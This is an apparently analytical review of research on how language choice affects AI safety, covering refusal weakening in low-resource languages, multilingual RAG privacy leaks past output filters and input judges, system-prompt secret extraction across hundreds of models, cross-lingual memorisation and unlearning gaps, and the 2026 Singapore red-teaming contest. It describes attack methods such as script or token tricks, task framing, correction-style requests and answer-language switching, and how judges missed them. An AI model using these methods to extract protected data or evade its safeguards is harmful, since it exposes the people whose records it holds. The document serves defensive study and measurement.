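Ifebi and colleagues found support for both sides, depending on the language. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and structure, so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by form. In languages with a moderate amount of training text, such as Turkish and Indonesian, their classifiers could still detect harm in the activations even where the models often answered the harmful requests. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers. The information seems to have faded in these two languages, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

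That conflicts with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who could still separate the two kinds of request in Yoruba, even though both teams studied the same Llama and Qwen models. The choice of layers may explain the difference, because Aziz and colleagues took their readings near the middle of the network. Matched pairs are also harder to separate than unrelated requests. Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since they didn't change the activations and observe the effect on the models' behavior.

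Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, put the fault in the link to English. They propose that a model learns a boundary between safe and unsafe requests in English, and that requests in other languages never reach it. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models of seven or eight billion parameters. For each language they subtracted the average activation for safe requests from the average for harmful ones, and calculated how much of the English direction the result contained:

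retained share = (English direction · other-language direction) / (English direction · English direction) × 100%

Here the directions keep their original lengths. A share of 100% would mean that a harmful request in Hausa moved the model as far along the English direction as one in English. The share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. In several cases it was negative, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower than safe ones.

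Native speakers also rewrote the requests with local idioms and references, to test whether cultural differences were weakening the refusals. The localised requests produced almost the same internal directions as the literal translations, and both were far from the English direction. For these four languages, unfamiliar wording therefore explains less of the weakening than the language itself does.

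A small retained share fits the argument of Aziz and colleagues. In the Khmer example, harmful requests move the model less far along the direction than English ones do, but they remain distinguishable from harmless requests. A negative share is harder to reconcile with it. Qwen2.5 retained −1% of the English direction in Swahili, yet Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Swahili requests usually scored higher than harmless ones in a model from the same family. Aziz and colleagues averaged the direction over ten languages and picked the layer where removing it affected refusal most. Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported layer 16 for every model, so they may have missed part of the signal.

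The retained share also predicts behaviour poorly. Oppong and colleagues estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of beginning an answer with a standard refusal phrase. Hausa had one of the weakest links to the English direction but the highest chance of refusal, at 3.6% for literal translations, while Swahili had 0.2%. The estimate misses refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language, and these models often switched languages or repeated themselves. The models also split Amharic script into so many small tokens that the activations may be distorted before safety training has any effect. Oppong and colleagues list this splitting as a possible confounder and call their evidence correlational.

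Current evidence suggests that the cause probably varies by language. For languages a model handles fairly well, the best-supported explanation is that it detects the harm in a request too weakly to trigger a refusal. For languages it barely handles, such as Guaraní, it may not detect the harm at all. A few dozen examples can adjust a weak signal of harm, but if the signal is missing, the model has to learn more of the language.

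All three studies of model internals used small open models because researchers need access to the activations, so it is unknown whether the same causes operate in the largest commercial models. In tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no gap between languages on plain requests, but large gaps with a jailbreak. A shortage of training text can't fully explain that pattern, because Sonnet 4 also gave unsafe answers to 45% of the jailbreak prompts in Chinese, a language with plenty of training text.

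### From refusals to leaks

None of these experiments gave a model protected records or made the right answer depend on who was asking. The closest test was the privacy violations category in the study by Mondal and colleagues, where attacks succeeded on 71% of Hindi prompts and 54% of Punjabi ones. Those prompts asked for help with invading people's privacy in general, not for the contents of a confidential file.

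The internal signal may also have little to do with company data. Researchers build it from the difference between dangerous requests and ordinary ones, and Dana's question about her manager's salary would count as ordinary. To refuse her, the assistant has to apply a rule about her role, and it may do so through a mechanism that these studies did not examine.

Still, if a model learned mainly from English examples to refuse improper requests for data, its refusals could weaken similarly in Khmer or Swahili. The refusal studies make this risk plausible, but measuring it requires experiments in which the model has access to confidential data it could leak.

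## Experiments that compare leakage by the language of the question

In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG* (August 2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang reported asking one system for personal data in five languages and recording what each safeguard stopped. English requests drew the most data out of the documents, but the only leaks that got past every safeguard were in Arabic and Swahili.

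### An English document store questioned in five languages

The team made 100 English documents in the style of workplace emails, medical notes, support tickets and legal extracts. Each contained one invented item of personal data. There were 20 each of names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identity numbers. Each document also had a unique harmless detail, such as a project name or ticket number, which the attacker knew and used to point the system to the right document. An employee might similarly know that a colleague's case exists without knowing what is in the file.

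For each document, the team phrased a request in three ways: as a direct question, as a request for a summary and as a question preceded by an example. A model translated the requests from English into Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili, which gave 1,500 requests.

The system searched the store and passed the five best matches to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, with an instruction to answer in the user's language. An output filter withheld any answer containing text that matched the format of an email address, a phone number or a nine-digit number. In the second half of the experiment, the team added an input judge, also Qwen2.5-7B, which received only the request and had instructions and examples in English. The system did not check who was asking, so these two safeguards were the only protection.

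A document counted as leaked in a language if at least one of the three phrasings produced the exact item.

### Leaks past the output filter

The filter stopped every leak of an email address, phone number or identity number in all five languages. These items look the same in a Swahili answer as in an English one. Names and addresses have no fixed pattern, so the comparison between languages uses only the 40 documents that contained them. Requests in English caused leaks from 87.5% of those documents, German 77.5%, Arabic 75%, Chinese 62.5% and Swahili 42.5%.

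With 40 documents per language, most of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 77.5% to 97.5% for English and 27.5% to 57.5% for Swahili, the only language whose interval is clearly separate from that of English. The experiment therefore supports the claim that leakage was higher in English than in Swahili, but it doesn't establish an order for the other three languages.

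Requests in other languages failed more often than English ones at two points. The search found the right document 16 to 29 percentage points less often, and the model repeated the personal data word for word 25 to 37 points less often. Poor translation caused part of this. The translator kept the project name or ticket number intact in only about 70–73% of requests, and a search for a garbled name is likely to miss the document. It also reduced roughly half of the direct questions in Chinese, German and Swahili to fragments of fewer than 30 characters, although a complete Chinese sentence can be that short.

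To check whether bad translations explained the whole result, the team looked only at documents whose identifying detail had survived translation in at least one phrasing. Leakage was still highest in English. Among the summary requests, none of which had been reduced to a fragment, the leakage rate was also highest in English, at 70%, compared with 47.5% in German and 30% in Swahili.

Exact matching may also have missed names written in Arabic or Chinese script, so the Arabic and Chinese rates may be too low. The team tried a looser score that accepted fragments of a name or address, which raised the rates by at most five points, but that score can't match a name across scripts either. This problem is less likely to have affected the Swahili rate, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet.

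### Adding the input judge

The judge blocked every English request, 96–98% of the Chinese, German and Arabic ones, and 76.7% of the Swahili ones. Leaks of names and addresses fell to zero in English, Chinese and German, to 7.5% of documents in Arabic and to 17.5% in Swahili.

The final rate is the product of two factors:

final leak rate = share of documents that leak before the judge × share of those documents that the judge lets through

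Here the judge "lets through" a document if it allows at least one of the requests that leaked it.

| Language | Leaked before the judge | Let through by the judge | Final leak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 0 of 35 | 0% |
| German | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 0 of 31 | 0% |
| Arabic | 30 of 40 (75.0%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | 7.5% |
| Chinese | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 0 of 25 | 0% |
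| Swahili | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17.5% |

When a model handles a language less well, both the attack and the judge can become less effective. Swahili requests extracted data half as often as English ones, but the judge missed so many of them that Swahili had the most leaks in the end. If Swahili requests had worked as well as English ones and the judge had stayed the same, the final leak rate would have been 87.5% × 41.2%, or about 36%. Replacing the answering model with one that is better at Swahili could therefore increase leaks, unless the company also improves the judge.

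The judge's average block rate overstates how well it prevents leaks. The judge allowed 23.3% of Swahili requests, and multiplying that by 42.5% predicts a final leak rate of about 10%. The actual rate was much higher, at 17.5%, because the attacker had three tries at each document and needed only one to succeed.

Where the team found no leaks in 40 documents, it estimates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3%. The intervals for Arabic and Swahili overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that questions in Swahili cause more leaks than questions in Arabic.

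### Why the judge missed Swahili requests

Translating the requests back into English before judging them lowered the block rate from 76.7% to 71.3% for Swahili and from 96.3% to 90% for Arabic. The drop for Swahili suggests that the judge, which had English instructions, wasn't missing requests just because it couldn't understand the language. Giving the judge instructions and examples in Swahili didn't help either, with a block rate of 74.7%.

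Li and colleagues suspect that the requests lost their meaning earlier, when the model first translated them out of English. A clear demand for someone's home address might have become a vague question about a case. The judge, given only that question, would allow it, and the answering model, which also has the document, would include the address. Translating the question back into English would not restore the lost meaning. However, the same model did both translations, so it may also have mistranslated good Swahili into English, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

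Two other judges gave mixed evidence. A simple list of suspicious words let through 8 of the 17 leaking Swahili documents, which fits the idea that translation had removed telltale words. But it also let through 12 of 25 Chinese documents, where the Qwen judge had missed none. Mistral-7B, another small open model, received the same English instructions as the Qwen judge and blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 requests. Either it is much better at recognising these attacks or it blocks almost everything. The team tested no harmless requests, so the results don't show how often any of these judges would have stopped Dana from asking about a leave balance.

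The size of the judge model probably matters too. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports tests of guards, which are models that check each step an AI agent is about to take. Researchers translated the user's request and left the agent's action unchanged. Small guards then let more attacks through, mid-sized open guards blocked more harmless steps, and the strongest commercial models barely changed their decisions. Amharic, the tested language with the least training text, caused the largest shifts, and rewording the request in English had far less effect. The weakness Li and colleagues found in Swahili is therefore more likely to recur in a company that uses a small open model as its judge than in one that pays for a leading model.

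Li and colleagues also showed the judge the source document along with the request. They took 17 requests, 5 in Arabic and 12 in Swahili, that had passed the judge with translated instructions and led to leaks. With the document attached, the judge blocked 15 of them. The table covers different leaks, which got past the judge with English instructions.

The 15 out of 17 result is promising, but weaker than it sounds. The team chose these requests because the judge had allowed all of them, so changing what the judge saw could only increase the number blocked. The researchers also supplied the correct document, which a real search would sometimes fail to find. Showing the judge a page of personal data may also make it more likely to block legitimate questions about that page.

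The audit's largest limitation is its reliance on Qwen2.5-7B, which translated the requests, judged them, translated them back and wrote the answers. A different translator or judge could change both columns of the table. The audit also used no requests written by native speakers. In the refusal tests by Marx and Dunaiski, attacks in isiXhosa and isiZulu worked better after native speakers had corrected and continued them, so native Swahili speakers might extract more from the documents than these requests did. But the judge might also find requests in clearer Swahili easier to recognise and block.

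### Records placed directly in the prompt

Part of the English advantage in that audit came from the search. Two experiments from November 2026 avoided this effect by putting the protected information in the system prompt, so the model always had it.

In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models invented records for three people and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own, with no judge or filter to enforce it. The rule was written in German, French or Italian, and the requests were in one of those three languages or in English, Swiss German or Romansh. The tests covered five workplaces, including a hospital portal and a personnel department, for a total of 90 combinations of workplace, rule language and request language.

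The experiments mainly tested Apertus, an open Swiss model. When the user asked directly for another person's social security number and diagnosis, the larger version leaked in 4% of requests and the smaller one in 26%. When the user instead presented a false detail and asked the model to correct it, the rates were 95% and 96%. Each rate is an average over six languages with equal numbers of requests, so to reach 96%, the smaller version must have leaked in roughly three-quarters or more of the requests in every language. The form of the request therefore affected leakage from Apertus much more than the language did.

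Other models behaved very differently. Gemma 4 31B leaked nothing for either kind of request, and Llama 3.3 70B leaked in response to 10% of the correction requests. Qwen3 32B refused every direct request but leaked in response to 66% of the correction requests.

The experiment is less informative about small differences between languages. Most of the smaller Apertus model's direct leaks occurred when the rule was in Italian, and they persisted after rewording. But the combinations with an Italian rule also used a different, smaller set of invented people, so Italian itself may not be the cause. A language model wrote all the requests, and no native speakers reviewed them. The model that checked the translations scored the Romansh and Swiss German versions lowest for naturalness.

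Two of Otroshi Shahreza's other findings affect how testers should count leaks. Apertus correctly answered 93% of yes-or-no questions about whether a person had a particular diagnosis. A pattern filter like the one in the document audit would find nothing to remove from a one-word answer in any language. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may be able to see it or system logs may record it. The smaller Apertus model exposed protected data in 87% of complete replies with reasoning switched on, and in 69% with it off. Most models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records into it. A tester who looks for leaks only in the language of the question could miss those translations.

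The second experiment covered far more models, but its results can't be used to rank languages. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) hid a random code in the system prompts of 363 models, later adding four newer ones, and had an AI agent try to extract it. The agent succeeded against 300 models, and 170 of those successes involved a language other than English, including 119 that involved French.

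The agent tried French first and stopped testing a model once it leaked its code, so later approaches were tested only on the models that hadn't leaked theirs. The results therefore don't show that French is unusually dangerous. If French and English had been equally effective and the agent had started with English, English would have had most of the easy successes.

### Memorised data is a separate problem

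In the experiments above, the model received the protected data along with the question. A model can also disclose data it memorised in training. The two kinds of leak can produce identical answers but have different remedies.

Suppose Dana's assistant reveals Tomas's salary in answer to a question in Swahili. If the figure came from the personnel files, checking permissions or deleting the file would prevent the next leak. If the company had fine-tuned the model on those files, neither remedy would work, because the salary may be stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers can tell the two cases apart by disconnecting the document store, clearing the assistant's memory and asking again.

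Language also affects the two leaks at different points. When an assistant searches a document store, the question has to retrieve the right file before the model can copy from it. A model recalls memorised data without searching, but the question usually has to resemble the training text. The 42.5% for Swahili in the document audit therefore can't be used to estimate how much a model would reveal in Swahili if the company had trained it on the same documents.

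### Recovering English training data through other languages

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues tested whether prompts in other languages can extract data from English web pages. They reported results for 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. For each item, they gave each model the English text that preceded it on the original page and checked whether the model continued with exactly that item. They then repeated the test with the text translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German.

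The attack worked in all four languages on all seven models. The table shows how many items the attack recovered from two models of similar size. Qwen2.5 7B was trained on text in many languages, while GPT-J 6B was trained mainly on English.

| Model and data | English | French | Italian | Spanish | German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, handles | 591 | 479 | 439 | 440 | 361 |
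| Qwen2.5 7B, emails | 328 | 210 | 204 | 227 | 193 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, phones | 285 | 54 | 58 | 61 | 10 |
| GPT-J 6B, handles | 1,020 | 426 | 450 | 444 | 337 |
| GPT-J 6B, emails | 726 | 121 | 114 | 108 | 109 |
| GPT-J 6B, phones | 495 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 5 |

English prompts recovered the most in every row, as expected, since the model may have seen that exact text. But translation reduced leakage much less for the Qwen model than for GPT-J. Qwen's French count for email addresses was 64% of its English count, compared with 17% for GPT-J. English secrets seem easier to extract through other languages when the model is better at those languages.

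Most attempts failed even in English. The Qwen model completed 7% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. The attacker also needed almost the original wording. Paraphrasing the text in English cut the number of handles and email addresses recovered to between a quarter and a third of the original number, and paraphrasing it in another language cut it to about a tenth. For the multilingual models, paraphrasing in English reduced recovery more than translating the text faithfully did.

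To check whether the models had already seen the translations, the team searched the web for 200 translated passages of each data type and found no exact copies. A more serious concern is that some answers may have been guesses, because a model given a person's name and employer can often work out their email address without having memorised it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much guessing contributes. They tested three older multilingual models in 32 languages, using data known to be in the training set. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt revealed most of the answer. Some prompts contained a fax number that differed from the target phone number by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded cases with such strong clues,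 recovery fell to almost zero in every language.

Guessing probably explains part of the pattern that Nazare and colleagues found. Names usually stay the same in translation, so a model can still guess an address built from a name when the question is in French, but it can't guess a phone number that way. Guessing alone wouldn't explain why a paraphrase that still mentions the same people recovers so much less, so another process probably contributes too. A test with random planted secrets would rule out guessing.

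Neither study tested models fine-tuned on a company's own files, the case that should worry companies most. Both tested models after general training on web text, where a given address may appear only once or twice. Fine-tuning may repeat the same company records many times.

### A medical comparison of four languages

Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, fine-tuned models on medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. They gave each model the openings of training texts and counted how many distinct passages it reproduced. With five-word openings, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000, the Spanish model over 6,000, the French model about 1,200 and the English model fewer than 1,000. With longer openings, the Italian model's count rose above 13,000.

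The English model, rather than the Italian one, was the most exposed to membership inference, an attack used to infer whether a particular text was in the training data. The team's attack was 59% accurate on the English model and no better than chance on the French one.

The researchers attribute the differences mainly to each language's redundancy, meaning how predictable a word is from its neighbours. Italian had the highest redundancy in their data. But Spanish had lower redundancy than English and still leaked more than six times as many passages with short openings, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation may be that some models memorise more than others regardless of language, since each language had its own small base model, built by different people from different text. The researchers also asked each model questions only in the language of its training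 data, so the study shows that testers should measure memorisation separately for each model they train, but not what happens when a user switches language.

### Protecting memorised data in more than one language

A protection developed in English may work less well in other languages. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on invented English texts containing names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses. They then asked the models about the people named in the texts, using English, French, Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese.

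They scored how close each model came to disclosing the data. The score takes the correct token's rank among all possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and averages the reciprocal of that rank over the *N* tokens of the secret:

score = (1/*N*) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_*N*)

A score of 1 means the model ranks every correct token first. If it ranked every correct token second, the score would be 0.5. The score measures risk, so a 20% lower score doesn't mean 20% fewer leaks.

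The team first tested an existing protection called DEPN, which looks for privacy neurons and switches them off. These are the small units in a model's layers that contribute most to private information in English text. DEPN reduced the score by 23.2% in English but by only 10.0–13.8% in the other five languages.

This gap varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction calculated from the team's detailed results was 21% in English and 8–14% in the other languages. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the reduction was between 16% and 19% in all six languages.

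Dong and colleagues then looked for the neurons involved in each language and found that some mattered in all six, while others mattered mainly in one. Switching off the shared neurons reduced the score most. Switching off those specific to the language of the question also reduced it, but switching off those specific to another language had little effect. This explains why an English-based method gives partial protection in other languages, since it covers some of the shared neurons but misses those specific to Japanese or French.

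The team's own method switches off both kinds. It reduced the average score across languages by 23.3–31.6%, depending on the model, but still left averages of 0.43 to 0.47. The correct tokens remained near the top of the models' rankings, so the method reduces the risk but is far from deleting the information.

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, removed them in one language and then tested for them in 173 other combinations of language and script. All three methods they compared removed nearly all access to the facts in the original language, but they removed at least 90% of access in 18%, 30% and 71% of the other languages. In the language where removal worked worst, between 26% and 75% of access remained.

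Even a change of alphabet could bring a fact back. In one example, the team removed a fact using questions in Romanised Hindi. The model's probability of answering correctly fell from 0.54 to almost zero when the question was in Romanised Hindi, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in Devanagari.

Removing facts from a model in one language sometimes works well in other languages too. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that one method made the target facts almost inaccessible in every language tested when it used English or Japanese examples, but left noticeable access when it used Arabic ones. With another method, removing facts in English left almost no access in Bengali (0.009 on a scale of accessibility), but removing them in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English. A company that has removed a record from a model therefore needs to check whether it is still accessible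 by asking for it in every language and script its staff use, including English.

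## The 2026 Singapore red-teaming exercise in English and regional languages

In January 2026, IMDA and the security company Terra Systems brought in people to carry out attacks in English and in their own languages, whereas Li and colleagues had attacked their document store with requests translated by a model. Attacks that varied how words were written or encoded succeeded far more often in the regional languages, IMDA's name for the non-English languages it tested. Attacks that relied on politeness or a show of authority succeeded more often in English. IMDA did not publish the number of attempts or any margins of error, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

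### The contest

Institutes in 14 Asia-Pacific countries each nominated five people who were proficient in English and a regional language. IMDA puts the number of testers at over 80, although 14 teams of five would make 70. They included AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists, and all of them had a training session first. They looked for data leaks in applications built on models, whereas IMDA's previous exercise, in 2024, tested models for bias.

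The contest lasted three hours. Testers attacked seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in the regional language assigned to their country. There were 12 regional languages, fewer than the number of countries, because Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore all tested Malay. Each application had a planted secret that was different for each tester, so nobody could score with someone else's answer.

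| Application | Difficulty | Design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BabyGPT | Easy | Chatbot with a secret in its system prompt and no real safeguards |
| GPT101 | Easy | Chatbot with a secret behind strict instructions, a keyword filter and a second model that monitored conversations |
| Vending Machine | Easy | Sales assistant that gave up the secret if a tester obtained an unauthorised purchase |
| AI-Coder | Medium | Coding assistant whose supposedly isolated workspace could control the host computer |
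| AI-Researcher | Medium | Web-reading assistant that could also reach private network addresses |
| Genie-MCP | Hard | File assistant with a faulty check on which folders it could open |
| AIAP | Hard | Invoice processor that read instructions hidden in an image |

AI-Coder, AI-Researcher and Genie-MCP contained ordinary software faults. A tester still had to get the model to cooperate, which may be easier in some languages than others, but the fault itself was the same in every language. Vending Machine tested whether a customer could talk an assistant into a bad sale, such as a drink priced too low. That would be a serious failure in a shop, but it wouldn't disclose protected information.

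Each application ran on either Google's Gemma 3 or SEA-LION v4, both with 27 billion parameters. The research programme AI Singapore made SEA-LION v4 by training Gemma 3 further for Southeast Asian languages. IMDA chose a model for each country based on the languages each model officially supported, but has not published which country got which model. A difference in results between two regional languages could therefore be due to the models.

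The contest used a compressed version of SEA-LION. Compression probably had little effect, since AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025) reports a performance loss of less than 0.5%. A bigger concern is that the uncompressed model "has not been aligned for safety", according to *Gemma SEA LION v4 27B IT*, a page about it by the hosting company Featherless. AI Singapore leaves safety training to whoever deploys the model. A company that uses a model with thorough safety training might see lower rates in every language and different gaps between languages.

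### Four pairs of success rates

IMDA sorted the attacks into four classes and calculated what share of attempts succeeded in each.

| Class of attack | How it works | English | Regional languages | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic asymmetry | Exploits an application's failure to recognise the same hidden intent in another language or dialect | 48.15% | 58.90% | +10.75 |
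| Token sensitivity | Exploits how the application processes characters, so that checks for whole words or standard text miss the request | 21.59% | 52.54% | +30.95 |
| Social and cultural bypasses | Uses local norms of politeness, familiarity or authority | 37.56% | 26.26% | −11.30 |
| Instructional displacement | Presents the request as a task, so that the application follows the user's framing over its own rules | 46.28% | 47.25% | +0.97 |

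The gap is large for token sensitivity and moderate for linguistic asymmetry. The token sensitivity result fits Ifebi and colleagues' finding that a small model refused far fewer harmful requests in Hindi typed in Latin letters than in the standard script.

Instructional displacement succeeded at nearly the same rate in English and the regional languages, in almost half of attempts, yet IMDA describes the two results in opposite terms. It says the English applications "consistently prioritised internal safety guardrails" and the regional ones could not keep to their system prompts. The tasks may explain why the rates are so close. IMDA lists instructional displacement among the most successful classes for six of the seven applications, including all three with software faults, where language should matter least.

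Social and cultural bypasses worked better in English, and IMDA doesn't explain why. It lists them among the most successful attacks only for Vending Machine, so their success rate may reflect improper sales more than leaks.

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were "far more secure" when testers used English. That description fits the token sensitivity result but not the other three results.

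### Whether the rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and are measured accurately.

Accuracy is the contest's main strength. Many studies rely on a scoring model, which may catch only some of the real successes and count some failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is:

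reported rate = (share of successes caught × α) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems. A scoring model that is 80% accurate on both can still produce measured success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of error on each. IMDA avoided this problem by counting an attack as successful only if it obtained the exact secret.

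The English and regional rates may not be comparable. IMDA says that the regional figures are averages over countries, but does not say whether it calculated the English figures the same way or pooled all the English attempts. The two methods can give different results. Suppose testers succeed in 8 of 10 attempts in one country and 27 of 90 in another. The average of the two countries' rates is 55%, but the pooled rate is 35%. Averaging by country also gives Malay three times the weight of Khmer or Thai.

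The mix of tasks also affects a group's overall success rate. Suppose that, in every language, 70% of attempts on easy tasks succeeded and 10% on hard ones did. A group that divided its attempts equally between the two would succeed in 40% of them, while a group that made three-quarters of its attempts on easy tasks would succeed in 55%.

The contest's rules may have produced such a difference. The first person to solve a task earned the most points, and its value fell as others solved it, so testers had a reason to start with whatever looked quickest. Everyone competed for three prizes in the English half, while in the regional half the best tester from each country won a prize, so people competed only with their own teammates. IMDA doesn't report how testers divided their time, or whether they had already solved a task in one language when they tried it in the other.

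Nobody can calculate confidence intervals for the published rates without the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and split equally between English and the regional languages, the 95% interval for the token sensitivity gap would exclude zero with about 17 attempts in each group. The gap for social and cultural bypasses would need about 130 in each group, the gap for linguistic asymmetry about 160, and the one-point gap for instructional displacement about 20,000.

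With so many testers, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap for token sensitivity. The two gaps of around 11 points are less certain, because one person's attempts resemble each other and a few persistent testers could have made many of the attempts. Only six people solved every task in both languages, which suggests that skill varied widely.

### One attempt in Khmer, 58 in English

A Cambodian tester got an application to reveal the secret on the first attempt in Khmer but needed 58 attempts in English. IMDA's final report, from June 2026, says the tester used the same simple question in both languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier summary, reports that the English attempts took 1.09 hours and shows a more elaborate argument in English than in Khmer. Both accounts could be true if the tester tried the simple question in English first and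 moved on to other approaches when it failed.

The summary attributes the difference to the application's poorer grasp of languages it was "not tuned for". That explanation is weak if the Khmer application ran on SEA-LION, because Featherless lists Khmer among the ten languages in SEA-LION's training. SEA-LION may have learned to converse in Khmer but not to refuse requests in it.

Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose every attempt had a 1 in 58 chance of success in both languages. The probability of succeeding at the first attempt in Khmer and needing at least 58 in English would be:

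1/58 × (57/58)^57 ≈ 0.0064

That would be rare for one tester on one task, but around 70 testers attacked seven tasks each, so IMDA had about 500 pairs of results to choose from. If all the tasks were that hard, a few pairs as extreme as this could occur by luck. Most were evidently much easier, which makes luck less likely, but the case is still the most striking of many and not a typical result.

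This case is also hard to reconcile with the average rates. If each English attempt had about a 48% chance of success, 57 failures in a row would be practically impossible. Either attempts varied enormously in difficulty, or IMDA counted them differently here. The earlier summary calls the 58 attempts "techniques", and neither document defines an attempt.

The application in this case appears to have been BabyGPT. According to a copy that one tester extracted, its system prompt told the model that security was not a concern and that it could trust the user completely. Few companies would give those instructions to an assistant that handles salaries.

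### Other examples from the contest

IMDA published a second comparison between English and Khmer, this time on GPT101. The English attempt failed and the Khmer one succeeded, but the requests differed in more than language. The English one asked for hints, while the Khmer one was presented as a language exercise, and IMDA acknowledges that the Khmer wording may have been more persuasive. Although the English result was labelled "no leak", the application gave three hints, including that the password, "sunflower", was something a gardener might grow.

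In another example, a tester asked BabyGPT the same Khmer question twice and got the secret only once. The secret had changed between attempts. IMDA suggests that the model broke the new secret, a long random string, into irregular tokens and so failed to apply its instruction to the whole string. But even identical attempts can differ by chance. If each had a 50% chance of success, exactly one of the two would succeed half the time. IMDA would have to repeat the question many times with each secret to test its explanation. Darshini Ramiah, who co-organised the exercise, told GovInsider that the team could not say definitively which tokens or patterns of syntax had caused such differences.

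The model also told the tester not to share the secret it had just disclosed. IMDA takes this as a sign that the application recognised the leak but couldn't prevent it. A simpler explanation is that the model was copying its system prompt, including the instruction to keep the secret.

The Singaporean testers did better with everyday Malay than with formal Malay, but a Japanese tester succeeded with a very formal request in Japanese after an equivalent one in English had failed. IMDA attributes the Japanese success to both its official tone and its "colloquial phrasing", which are hard to reconcile. Neither example shows that casual or formal wording is more effective in general, so testers should probably try several registers in each language.

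For Vending Machine, IMDA shows one successful attack in English and one in Chinese. Both got the assistant to respond as if the price had fallen. IMDA suggests that safety training may have been weaker in Chinese, since a simpler request worked in that language, but it doesn't report trying the simpler version in English.

Vietnamese testers solved their easy tasks within half an hour. They then tried the same approach, still in Vietnamese, on applications set up in other regional languages such as Malay, where it worked less well. IMDA concludes that each language has its own weaknesses. But the testers changed the language of the application, not the language of their requests, and some of those applications may have run on the other model.

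### Secrets in the system prompts of 363 models

In their Nevan study, Serpa and colleagues tested far more models than the Singapore contest did. They included every suitable text model that OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, listed on 6 October 2026. They gave each model the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an instruction not to reveal it in any form, including translation.

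The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. The testing software hid the code from the agent and told it only whether an answer contained the exact string. Once a model disclosed its code, the agent moved on to the remaining models.

Of the 363 models, 296 (82%) leaked the code. Seventeen could not take part, for example because they produced only audio or had gone offline, so the rate among the rest was 86%. Fifty models did not reveal the code in any attempt. The team later added four newer models, which all leaked it, bringing the number of models that leaked to 300.

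The 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once during a long campaign, while IMDA's figures are shares of attempts, so the difference doesn't mean that Nevan was more effective than the Singapore testers. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first jailbreak had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. In their own test, Llama 2 7B complied at least once with 83% of plain requests when each was repeated 50 times with the model's randomness set high.

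Non-English languages featured in 170 of Nevan's 300 leaks. But Serpa and colleagues include in this figure any attack that asks for an answer in another language, even if the request is in English. The most productive technique accounts for 116 of the 119 leaks involving French, and their published example of it is an English request for an answer in another language. Most of the 170 leaks are therefore weak evidence about employees who ask questions in other languages.

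The order of the attacks gives weak evidence that French was not especially dangerous. That first technique, with answers in French, worked on about a third of the models that could respond. A later technique that used only English worked on about a third of the models still in the queue, all of which had withstood the French attack. If French had been especially dangerous, we would expect the English technique to work much less often on these models.

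Other languages sometimes worked after English and French had failed. The agent ran unattended for five and a half hours and got codes from 59 more models, 50 of them with attacks that involved another language. French and 32 other languages produced at least one leak each. Among those 32, the totals ranged from seven leaks for Korean to one each for Irish, Yoruba and Sesotho. However, the agent usually changed its technique along with the language, and every additional attempt gave it another chance to succeed. The team didn't run the same attacks in English for comparison, and leaves a full test of every model, technique and language for future work.

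Changing language didn't help the agent against the most resistant models. In the final stage, the agent held 544 conversations in many languages with 52 models and got no codes. That is only about ten conversations per model, too few to rule out occasional leaks.

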